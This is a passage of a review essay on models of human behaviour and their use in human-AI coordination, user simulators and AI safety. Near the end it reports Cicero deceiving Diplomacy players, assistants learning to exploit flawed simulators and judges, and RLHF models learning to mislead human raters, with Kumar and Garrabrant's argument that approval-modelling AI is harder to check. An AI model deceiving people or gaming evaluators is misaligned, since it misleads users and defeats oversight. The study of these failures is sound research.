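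Binz and colleagues' best answer to the critics is an example of how Centaur can help build a theory. In an existing experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most accurate expert.

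The researchers turned this into a formal model and compared it with others on a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The model scored 181.7, better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In one, the best and worst experts liked product A, and everyone except the best expert liked product B. The model predicted B, but the participant chose A. In all the missed choices, people sided with a better expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, the score fell to 71.7.

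The final model fits as well as Centaur, and a psychologist can read it. It still needs a test in a new experiment, because the researchers changed it after seeing which choices the earlier version missed. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in the same way. They treat a model's accuracy as an estimate of how predictable people are in an experiment, and look for places where a theory predicts people's choices less accurately. They trust the estimate only for the kinds of experiments the model was trained on.

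Another approach is to make the network small enough to understand, as Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar did in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025). A recurrent network carries numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and reward. Theirs had only one to four units, each holding one number. Across six reward-learning tasks, these networks often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than classical handcrafted models, and about as well as larger networks.

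With so few numbers, a researcher can plot the whole strategy. In the standard handcrafted model of learning from reward, the value of an option changes like this after each choice:

change in value = α × (reward − present value)

In the standard model, if the learning rate α is 0.3 and the reward is 1, an option valued at 0 rises by 0.30 and one valued at 0.8 rises by 0.06. A graph of the change against the current value is a straight line. If the graph for a fitted network is curved, the person's rate of learning depends on what they already expect, which the standard model leaves out. The researcher still has to work out what each number means. This method would also be much harder to use for a game like four-in-a-row, where a player has to keep track of many things.

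AI can also search for theories in the form of short programs. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues had a language model write variations on existing programs. Their system fitted each program to recorded choices by people, rats or fruit flies on a reward-learning task, scored its predictions and gave the best programs back to the language model as starting points. For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best handcrafted model. Oh and Gobet report that models written by a similar system, GeCCo, matched or beat both Centaur and the best handcrafted models.

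A readable program is only a hypothesis about how people think. A long search may find several programs that fit the data equally well but follow different steps. The advantage over Centaur is that a researcher can work out where two programs' predictions differ and test those cases next.

### What each kind of model is good for

The handcrafted models, tiny networks and short programs are more useful than Centaur for explaining behaviour, because their failed predictions can show which assumption was wrong. Centaur is more useful for finding out how much is left to explain. Orr and colleagues suggest that its developers drop the claims about cognition and focus on practical predictions, for example in medicine or disaster response, as long as errors would not be too dangerous.

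Engineers can often accept this tradeoff. A program that coaches four-in-a-row players can rely on a black-box model if the players resemble those in the training data. If they don't, knowing the mechanism helps the engineer judge whether the predictions will still hold.

Someone who wants to manipulate people also needs to predict what they will do, but not to explain it. A shop that can show customers ten versions of a page needs to know which version will sell the most, but not why. A model could therefore be useful for steering people's choices even if it explains nothing about how they think, and a good theory of memory might be of little use to a manipulator.

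Accuracy alone is not enough for manipulation either. A model also has to predict how choices change with the things the manipulator controls. The 80% rule predicts its participant fairly well, but it gives the same prediction whatever the shop puts on the page. Oh and Gobet's evidence against the shortcut theory is that their models respond to what people see, which is therefore also a reason to take misuse more seriously. They have released the weights. They acknowledge that others could misuse such models, but consider the risk limited because theirs learned from abstract laboratory tasks.

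## Do explicit models of people make AI a better partner?

Collins and colleagues want engineers to build a model of the user into an AI partner, instead of hoping that one emerges from training. Many experiments relevant to this advice use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. To make and serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Both cooks earn the same points for every soup, so they do best when they divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

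### Why practising with a copy fails

A standard way to train a game-playing program is self-play, in which it plays a huge number of games with copies of itself. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why it works less well for cooperation. A program that expects a perfect opponent benefits when a human opponent makes a mistake, but a program that expects a perfect partner does worse when a human partner makes one. In their example, an AI makes a move that would earn the pair 8 points if its partner replied well, but the partner replies badly and the pair earns 1 point, the worst possible result.

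Self-play agents, which train with copies of themselves, also settle on arbitrary habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with a person who went the other way until the person gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

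Carroll and colleagues tried to fix this with a model of how people play. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a small neural network to predict a player's next action from features such as the distance to the nearest onion. Unlike inverse planning, this method, called behaviour cloning, copies what people do without inferring their goals or beliefs. A new agent then learned by trial and error with the network as its partner. The researchers trained this network on half of the recordings and a second one, for testing, on the other half.

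When paired with the test imitation, the self-play agents scored far less than they did with copies of themselves, and the agent trained with the human model did much better. The researchers also had 60 people play all five kitchens, with each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both self-play methods in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its overall lead over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, but fell just short of significance (p = 0.06) when they included all the games. People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which probably narrowed the gap.

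In another test, the researchers wrote a planning program that calculated its best actions from a prediction of what its partner would do. It did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it planned with one imitation of a human player and played with the other, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing. The two imitations came from the same kind of data, so even a slightly misspecified human model (one whose assumptions about how people choose are wrong) can ruin a plan that depends on it. The loops happened partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from the players to save computation.

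### Varied partners instead of human data

An imitation of a person behaves less predictably than a copy of the agent, so the agent might have benefited from the variety rather than the likeness to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got good results from variety alone. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points, so that the agents picked up different habits, and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96.

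In a study with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained on a human model (p < 0.001). People also preferred this agent, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.047). Including unskilled partners in training was essential. When paired with an imitation of a person, the agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with fully trained partners.

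The human model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen, about a third as much play as Carroll and colleagues had, and trained the model on half of it. Their result shows that training with many artificial partners can work better than training with one crude imitation of a person.

A different weakness of artificial partners is that they all learn to maximise the score, while a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a partner who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method ignored this preference and produced mixed soups that scored nothing.

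Such agents can also fail to take over a job that nobody is doing. In *PopGen* (2026), a scripted partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. A self-play agent, which had specialised in plating, didn't fetch any either, so there was nothing to serve. An agent trained with a more varied population put about five onions in the pot per game.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined artificial partners with human data. They trained a network on recorded games to summarise a player's style in 16 numbers and predict what a player with that style would do next. Picking new numbers produces a new partner. The researchers then used at most a few dozen recordings of people to adjust the network and pick numbers close to human styles.

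They compared nine agents in a study with 80 people. One of the two kitchens was new and offered both onions and tomatoes, which allows more ways of cooking and more ways of spoiling a soup. The table gives the average scores of some of the human–AI teams:

| What the agent practised with | Onion kitchen | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial partners, method of Strouse and colleagues | 26 | 34 |
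| Artificial partners with deliberately incompatible habits | 57 | 27 |
| Artificial partners trained to be more varied | 76 | 64 |
| Imitation of people | 54 | 85 |
| Generated partners, no human data | 81 | 88 |
| Generated partners, adjusted to human data | 91 | 93 |

Imitating people now beat the method of Strouse and colleagues in both kitchens, reversing the 2021 result. A more varied population still beat imitation in the onion kitchen, but not in the kitchen with more possible strategies. Generated partners adjusted to human data did best, although their lead over plain imitation in the second kitchen could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Without human data, generated partners scored 10 points lower in one kitchen and 5 lower in the other, so most of the success came from having a wide range of partners.

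The agent trained with incompatible partners did worst in the second kitchen because it never learned to use tomatoes. A year earlier, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested the same method in the ring-shaped kitchen, where 25 people played with several agents. Only the agent trained this way outscored an expert human partner (p = 0.045), so a ranking from one kitchen doesn't carry over to another.

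### Practising in many kitchens

Most of these agents practised in the same kitchen where they were tested, while people can cook in a kitchen they have never seen. Carroll and colleagues had speculated that self-play might work better if an agent had to practise in many layouts, because habits that suit only one kitchen would no longer work. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens. The agent practised only with itself, but the layouts kept changing.

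They then had 80 people play in two kitchens that this agent had not trained in. It scored higher than an agent built with the method of Strouse and colleagues, even though that agent had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. The best existing method for a single kitchen, E3T, adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict the partner's actions. The new agent scored lower than E3T, but people rated it as easier to work with, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that stepping aside loses points when the person is following a poor strategy. Someone choosing a household robot might reasonably prefer an agent that scores slightly lower but stays out of the way.

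In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also made the agent predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. That depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict well. In a test with 73 people, their method had the highest average score of six, and people rated it best at adapting to them.

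The agent behaved differently with skilled and unskilled partners. In one situation, it held an onion near a pot that contained one onion, while a pot further away contained two. With a well-trained partner, it usually used the near pot, since the partner would probably bring the third onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the far pot and complete that soup itself. The researchers could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. When the agent played with people, these estimates loosely matched the players' self-reported experience.

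This agent contains a model of people, but it learned that model from artificial partners, and nobody specified how people think. Its success counts against the claim that a good partner needs an explicit theory of people, at least in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues did not include an agent trained on human data in their test with people, so the result does not show that human data is useless.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

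Arbitrary habits matter even more when players have to negotiate. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players competing for control of Europe make deals in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A program trained only with copies of itself may make moves that no human ally would understand or support. Imitating people isn't enough either, because programs trained that way play worse than the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

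Human-anchored planning combines imitation with search. A network trained on human games first estimates how likely a person would be to make each move. The program then looks for the policy, meaning a probability for each move, that maximises this quantity:

expected value − λ × divergence from the human policy

The divergence is zero when the program's probabilities equal the human ones and grows as they move apart. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the program gives up to stay close to human play. The best policy turns out to be:

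P(move) ∝ human probability × exp(value / λ)

For example, suppose that in a certain position people support their ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. Supporting has a value of 0 and attacking has a value of 1. With λ = 1, the two products are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and 0.2 × exp(1) = 0.544. The program attacks with probability 0.544 / 1.344 = 0.405, about twice as often as people do. With λ = 0.25, the second product is 0.2 × exp(4) = 10.9, and the probability of attacking rises to 0.932. With λ = 10, the probability is 0.216, so the program plays almost like a person. If people chose both moves equally often, the formula would reduce to the softmax choice rule with β = 1/λ.

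*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested the program in a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation network and played much better. With λ = 0.001, it was at least as strong as programs whose search was not kept close to human play, and it still matched human moves far better than they did.

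Meta used human-anchored planning in Cicero (2022), which plays the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. Cicero predicts the other players' moves partly from what they have said, plans its own moves, and has a language model write messages that fit the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

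Later work has questioned how much of this success came from cooperation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) concludes that Cicero can win most games through strategy but has not mastered communication and persuasion. To master them, it would need to keep its words consistent with its actions, discuss alliances as well as tactics, and be able to persuade and deceive, which people still did better.

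Cicero did mislead people, however. Peter Park and colleagues pointed to a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea and then promised to defend England if anyone moved there. Its developers had tried to make it honest by training it to write messages that matched its plans, but its plans could change after it sent a message. Human-anchored planning doesn't prevent this, because the human policy favours keeping a promise only as much as people usually do. If the program in the example above had promised to support its ally, it would break that promise 93% of the time with λ = 0.25. A human model can make a program's moves easier to understand without making the program trustworthy.

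### Inferring what someone is trying to do

The Overcooked agents never had to infer the goal, because the game gives points for soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed goal and doesn't infer what people want in general. An assistant in someone's home usually has to work out what the person wants, so an explicit model of that person may be more useful there.

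*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) presents such an assistant, called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and that the person's actions and instructions are parts of that plan. It combines the two kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | plan for that goal)

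The second factor comes from inverse planning. A language model estimates the third, the probability that someone with that plan would say those words.

Suppose someone takes four plates from a cupboard and says, "Can you get the knives?" An assistant that only listens doesn't know how many knives to bring. One that only watches knows that four people are eating, but not whether they need knives. An assistant that does both brings four knives. If the person's plan also requires forks and they are in the same drawer, it can bring those too, even though the person didn't mention them.

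The researchers tested CLIPS on puzzles with doors and keys and on tasks in a simulated home. It identified goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than GPT-4V, inverse planning from actions alone, and a literal instruction follower based on a language model. Its judgments of what the person wanted and how best to help also correlated strongly with those of human raters.

These results support combining words with actions, but they are weaker evidence that CLIPS is a good partner. Agreeing with human judges is different from helping a person who can change their mind or correct the assistant. GPT-4V is also far behind the models of 2026, which may handle such requests well without an explicit model of the person. One advantage of CLIPS is that an engineer can inspect the probability it assigned to each possible goal.

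### Finding the mistake in someone's head

Sometimes a person's goal is clear, but an assistant needs to work out what the person believes to find the misunderstanding. Collins and colleagues want a programming assistant to explain why code behaves as it does and to adapt to what the programmer doesn't know. WatChat, which Kartik Chandra and colleagues developed in 2024, does this for a narrow range of problems.

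In the programming language JavaScript, for instance, "5" + 3 gives "53", while "5" − 3 gives 2. The quotation marks show that the 5 is text. The plus sign joins the two items as text if either one is text, while the minus sign always converts both to numbers. A programmer who expected the first result to be 8 may believe that JavaScript always turns text into numbers before doing arithmetic.

WatChat represents a possible misconception as an altered set of rules for the language. It searches for rules under which the code would have done what the programmer expected, then writes an explanation that corrects where those rules differ from the real ones. An ordinary debugging tool might only suggest converting the "5" to a number, which fixes this line, but the programmer may make the same mistake in the next one. WatChat's approach is similar to how a tutor diagnoses the child who subtracts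 the smaller digit from the larger.

Chandra and colleagues built versions of WatChat for JavaScript and for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. They compared both versions' explanations with ones written by people. WatChat's explanations shared important features with the human ones that a leading language model's explanations lacked. A more useful test would measure whether programmers make fewer mistakes after reading WatChat's explanations. The method also needs exact rules to alter, which exist for a programming language but not for most things people misunderstand, such as a medical diagnosis or a tax law.

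### When does working with AI help?

Most human–AI teams today are more like a doctor reading an AI's recommendation than like two cooks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time, an AI 80% and the team 76%. Teams tended to do worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something, such as a text.

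A reanalysis has since found this verdict too pessimistic, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (October 2026) reports in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, which emphasises what people learn as they work with AI. Someone who finds out after each decision whether the AI was right can learn when to overrule it, but a short experiment without feedback gives them no chance to do so. The Overcooked studies offer a similar reason for caution about first encounters, since Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over successive games even though they kept changing partners.

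Learning will not correct every mistake, because people may misjudge how much an AI's agreement tells them. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a mathematical model of this problem by Dingwen Kong and colleagues at MIT. The model accounts for people's biases and how the AI works, and predicts when advice will help or harm. A central finding is that even a very capable assistant won't make someone more accurate if they don't realise it is telling them something they already know.

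Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, then sees a shadow on a scan that raises the probability to 70%. An AI looks at the scan and also reports 70%. If the AI had separate evidence of equal strength, the two together would justify a probability of 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, the probability should stay at 70%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent becomes too confident and may skip a further test that would have revealed a mistake. The model also covers people's general tendency to trust an AI too much or too little.

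Here, the designer can use a model of the person without building it into the AI. Zewe describes how the model could identify cases in which a radiologist is likely to take the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The interface could then show how uncertain the AI is and suggest looking for other evidence.

Designers could also use the model to train an AI that makes up for gaps in what its users know. For example, a radiologist might read 80 of 100 scans correctly. One AI reads 85 correctly, the same 80 plus 5 that the radiologist gets wrong. Another reads only 75 correctly, but these include 15 of the radiologist's 20 mistakes. The team can get at most 85 scans right with the first AI but up to 95 with the second, even though the second is less accurate on its own. To reach 95, the radiologist must know which scans to leave to the AI.

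## Can assistants learn to help by practising on simulated people?

The Overcooked agents learned to cooperate by practising with artificial partners. Developers can train a conversational assistant in much the same way, with another language model, called a user simulator, playing the person who wants help. The simulator can take part in any number of long conversations, and no real person has to use a half-trained assistant.

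The main recent case is humans&, a company co-founded by Noah Goodman, one of the inventors of RSA. It built a user model called Persimmon and trained an assistant, Ampersand (October 2026), by having it practise on that model. The company is betting that a better model of people will produce a more helpful assistant. Other researchers have now tested that idea in controlled experiments.

### The training loop

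Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used a typical version of the loop. They began with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a language model summarise what each user wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. They gave this goal to the simulator but not to the assistant, which had to work it out from the conversation.

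The simulator and the assistant then talked for up to five rounds. Two other language models, which could see the goal, each rated the conversation from 0 to 10, and their average rating was the assistant's reward. The training algorithm then made the assistant's responses in high-scoring conversations more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. For example, if four conversations about the same goal score 4, 5, 6 and 9, their average is 6, so the algorithm strongly reinforces the responses in the last conversation and discourages those in the first two.

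Developers can also give the simulator a profile, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?* describes another design, in which the simulated user also judges whether the conversation achieved its goal. This is simpler, but a simulator that is too easily satisfied will reward poor help.

### Why assistants play users badly

The most common simulator is an ordinary assistant model told to act like a user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, found that such models imitate users poorly, and that better assistants make worse simulators. Developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised answers without mistakes, but real users often type as little as possible, reveal what they want bit by bit, and phrase requests confusingly.

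Assistant models also write messages that are too similar when they play the user. On a measure of how much the wording of opening messages varies, GPT-4o scored 74%, while real users scored 94%.

In one test of whether simulators were too cooperative, a simulated user asked a question such as who sang a certain song. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and suggested something else, such as exploring unusual musical instruments. A person who wanted to know the singer would probably refuse. Assistant models playing the user were more likely to drop the question and accept the suggestion than models trained to play users.

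An assistant that practises with another assistant has a similar problem to the self-play cooks, which acted as if their partners would behave the way they did. It gets little practice with vague requests, or with people who lose patience and leave.

### Simulators built from human data

Developers usually train language models to predict the assistant's side of a conversation. Naous and colleagues built a better simulator, UserLM, by training a model to predict the user's side instead, given a one-sentence summary of the user's goal and the conversation so far. It also learned to predict when the user would stop. They trained it on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, and didn't divide any person's conversations between the training and test data, so that they could test the model on people it had never seen.

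The researchers measured UserLM's predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each piece of text, so lower is better. On a separate collection of conversations, the larger UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4, and a version with 1 billion had 10.3. The best of the other models had 20.8. UserLM worked better when the researchers started from a model not yet trained as an assistant.

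When UserLM played the user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.6% when an assistant model played the user. An assistant's score therefore depends heavily on which model plays the user. But 57.4% may not be the right figure for real people, since a simulator that garbled the problem would also lower the score. The evidence that UserLM is more realistic comes from the separate tests of its language and behaviour.

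HumanLM is a Stanford simulator meant to reproduce particular people. Stanford SNAP's *HumanLM-Opinion* is the version for comments on personal dilemmas. Choi explains in *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators* that the model receives a profile of the person's demographics, interests, values, communication style and statistics. Its training rewards it for matching the person's likely stance, emotions and beliefs, not only their phrasing. Another language model judges the match against what the person wrote.

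In a study with 111 people, HumanLM's responses won on overall similarity 41.4% of the time, according to the model card on FriendliAI. The model it was built on won 30.6% of the time, and a version trained by a more standard method won 27.9%. HumanLM had a clear lead, but the two simpler models together won 58.5% of the time. Participants rated 76.6% of HumanLM's responses as quite natural or indistinguishable from a human's, though a response can sound human without being what a particular person would say.

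Profiles are often incomplete, so Choi's group hid each part of the profile 60% of the time during training. This improved HumanLM's score by 15% when the full profile was available. With only one part available, the model kept 86–90% of its full-profile score. These results concern opinions about moral dilemmas on Reddit, and a model that can predict a person's opinions may still be unable to predict how that person would react to a confusing answer from an assistant.

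Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, a project led from the University of Washington, kept the ordinary role-playing simulator and changed its instructions. They worked with simulated customers of shops and airlines. A program generated a set of personas for each task, starting from four traits: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model then repeatedly rewrote the program, and the researchers kept the versions with the highest scores:

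score = weight₁ × human-likeness + weight₂ × coverage

The two weights add up to 1. A classifier estimated human-likeness from 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their length and how often the customer pushed back. Coverage measured how well the personas spanned the range of real customers. Without the coverage term, the program could score well by producing many copies of one convincing persona. Suppose one program scores 0.9 for human-likeness and 0.3 for coverage, and another scores 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the more varied program scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.60. The coverage term also makes it harder for the program to exploit the classifier's errors with behaviour that no real customer would show.

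People who didn't know which conversations were simulated rated the new customers as human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Assistants trained with these customers completed 17% more tasks than assistants trained on the standard simulator when faced with difficult behaviour that was not in their training. The benchmark's customers were also simulated, so this result doesn't show how the assistants would do with real ones.

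### How an assistant exploits a simulator's flaws

Training reinforces whatever earns a high score with the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is unrealistic. The assistant doesn't need to intend this or to know that the user is simulated.

Suppose an assistant can either answer a vague request immediately or first ask five detailed questions. An immediate answer scores 6 with both simulated and real users. The simulator always answers all five questions, which leads to a response that scores 9, so training teaches the assistant to ask them. But if only 30% of real users answer the questions and the rest leave with nothing, the average score with real users is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, less than half what the assistant would have scored by answering immediately.

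Worse, the song example suggests that an assistant can earn a high score by steering users away from hard questions if the simulator accepts whatever the assistant proposes and then reports satisfaction. Suh and colleagues guarded against this by letting separate judges see the user's original goal. That safeguard doesn't help with the five questions, because the judges would correctly conclude that the simulated user got a good answer.

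Judges have flaws too, and an assistant can learn to score well with a particular judge. Suh and colleagues therefore used one set of language models as judges in training and another in their main automated test.

### Changing only the simulator

To find out how much a simulator contributes, researchers need to train the same assistant several times, changing only the simulated user and keeping the goals, judges and training method the same. Suh and colleagues did this with a small assistant of 3 billion parameters. Three of their simulators were role-playing models, and they trained another simulator on real users' messages, as Naous and colleagues had done.

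They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with real users. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the starting one, and how many requirements it met:

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the starting assistant | Requirements met |
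|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing model with a random persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Realistic opening messages explain only part of the advantage of human data, and later messages must matter too. In a direct comparison, the assistant that had practised with the model of real users beat the one that had practised with real opening messages 60% of the time. The advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, acting out roles and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. Practice with a realistic user seems to help an assistant work out what someone wants more than it helps it solve the problem.

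In the more important test, 283 people talked to the assistants and said which they preferred. The assistant trained with a role-playing model had learned to score higher with its simulated user, but it won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58.1% against the starting assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with role-play, both statistically significant results.

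This is the best evidence so far that the choice of simulator matters to real people. The benefit was smaller with people than on WildBench, where an assistant given the same kind of training won 68.4% of comparisons. WildBench comes from the same source as the simulator's training data. The assistant also writes only one reply in each conversation, so an early mistake can't affect what the user says next.

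Researchers can check an assistant more cheaply by testing it with a simulator it hasn't practised with. When Suh and colleagues did this, the assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator built from human data, but the assistant trained with that simulator still did well with the role-playing models. Testing with several simulators can therefore expose some overfitting before anyone recruits participants, although it will miss any flaw that all the simulators share.

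### Does better prediction produce better help?

Suh and colleagues also varied the size of the simulators. Assistants that practised on simulators trained on human data, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, beat the starting assistant on WildBench 68%, 68% and 75% of the time. With role-playing simulators, the rate rose only from 61% at 14 billion parameters to 63% at 32 billion. Naous and colleagues had found that a larger model trained on human data predicts users better, so the two studies suggest that better prediction leads to better help, though neither measured both in the same experiment.

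Variety may also matter more than realism. A simulator trained on real messages is more realistic than a role-playing one, but it is also more varied and less cooperative. In Overcooked, sufficiently varied partners built without any human data worked nearly as well as partners modelled on human data. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a simulator that is as varied and difficult as real users but behaves in ways that people don't. If an assistant trained with it did as well with people as one trained with the realistic simulator, realism would not explain the benefit.

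Even if realism is the reason, the result doesn't favour explicit theories of the mind. The best simulator learned to imitate messages, much as Centaur learned to imitate choices, without a built-in account of how users form beliefs or choose words. The experiment supports collecting data from real users, but leaves open whether adding ideas such as inverse planning or RSA would help further.

### What Ampersand's score means

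Ampersand Tutor, a tutoring version of the assistant from humans&, scored 0.754 on a tutoring benchmark, while the model it started from scored 0.500. We can't tell from this comparison how much of that large improvement is due to Persimmon. The choice of exercises, the scoring and the amount of practice could all have contributed. On WildBench, even the assistant trained with the most basic role-playing simulator beat its starting model.

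To isolate Persimmon's contribution, humans& could train a second tutor from the same starting model, keeping the exercises, scoring and number of conversations the same but having an ordinary assistant play the students. It could also train tutors with earlier, less accurate versions of Persimmon and check whether more accurate versions produce higher-scoring tutors.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure what students learn. In August, the non-profit AI institute Ai2 (2026) introduced a tutoring benchmark called TutorMoments. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real lessons and marked the moments when a tutor had to choose between giving help and letting the student do more of the reasoning. From each of these moments, one language model takes over as the tutor and another plays the student. Models that were told only to tutor well tended to help too much. Although the situations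 come from real lessons, no real student receives the model's replies.

One weakness of simulated students is that the language model playing them can usually solve the problem already. A child who thinks that 52 − 17 is 45 will keep making the same mistake until someone explains borrowing. A language model playing that child might give the right answer after any encouraging remark, and a tutor that practised with it could learn that encouragement is enough. Naous and colleagues tested for a similar failure by having a simulated user ask a question and the assistant ask for the answer in return. Their user models were better than assistant models at staying in the role of someone who didn't know the answer.

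A trial with real students would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign students to Ampersand Tutor, the starting model or a tutor trained with ordinary role-play, then give them new problems to solve without help a few weeks later. They should also ask students whether they liked their tutor, because a tutor that solves most of each problem for students may be popular but teach them very little.

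## Why have some safety researchers argued against AI that models people?

The risk that a tutor will please students without teaching them is one case of a broader problem that Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) described in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They argued that an AI that has learned what people approve of is harder to check than one that hasn't, and that its failures could be worse. Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and wanted more research on building it safely without human models.

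These researchers distinguish what people would want after careful reflection from how they judge whether they are getting it, such as by looking at a plan and approving it. A human model captures how people judge, so an AI that uses one can get better at producing plans people approve of without the plans becoming any better for them.

### Harder to check

Their main example is an AI that designs the public transport of a new city. The engineers aren't sure that the AI is safe, so they first try it on made-up cities. The designs look sensible and come with supporting figures and arguments. Whether the engineers should trust them depends on what the AI has learned. If it has learned about trains and passenger flows but nothing about engineers, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it has also learned what engineers approve of, a bad design may look just as convincing.

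Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of the designs an AI might produce are good, and that 90% of the good ones look good. The table follows 1,000 designs from each kind of AI:

| What the AI has learned | Good designs that look good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the domain (5% of bad designs look good) | 90 | 45 | 0.67 |
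| Also what people approve of (60% of bad designs look good) | 90 | 540 | 0.14 |

The engineers are equally careful in both cases, but in the second their approval is much weaker evidence that a design is good. They need an independent check whose weaknesses the AI has not learned. Suppose they also run every design that looks good to them through a traffic simulation that the AI has no information about, and that 90% of good designs pass it but only 5% of bad ones do. Then 81 good designs and 27 bad ones from the second AI would pass both checks, which raises the chance that a design is good from 0.14 to 0.75.

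The example assumes that both AIs produce good designs equally often. An AI that understands passengers might design better stations, but 57% of all its designs would have to be good for its good-looking ones to be as trustworthy as the first AI's.

Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If the engineers reject a strange design, adjust the AI and try again, they may select a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less dangerous because engineers can repeat it only a limited number of times, whereas an AI with a human model can test every candidate design against its prediction of what people will say.

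The closest experimental test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a model to score well with a second network that imitates human ratings. In one task, a language model read a story, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. After RLHF, people accepted the model's answers more often, though its accuracy had hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the reward and from 47% to 70% with another. This share corresponds to the percentage of bad designs that look good.

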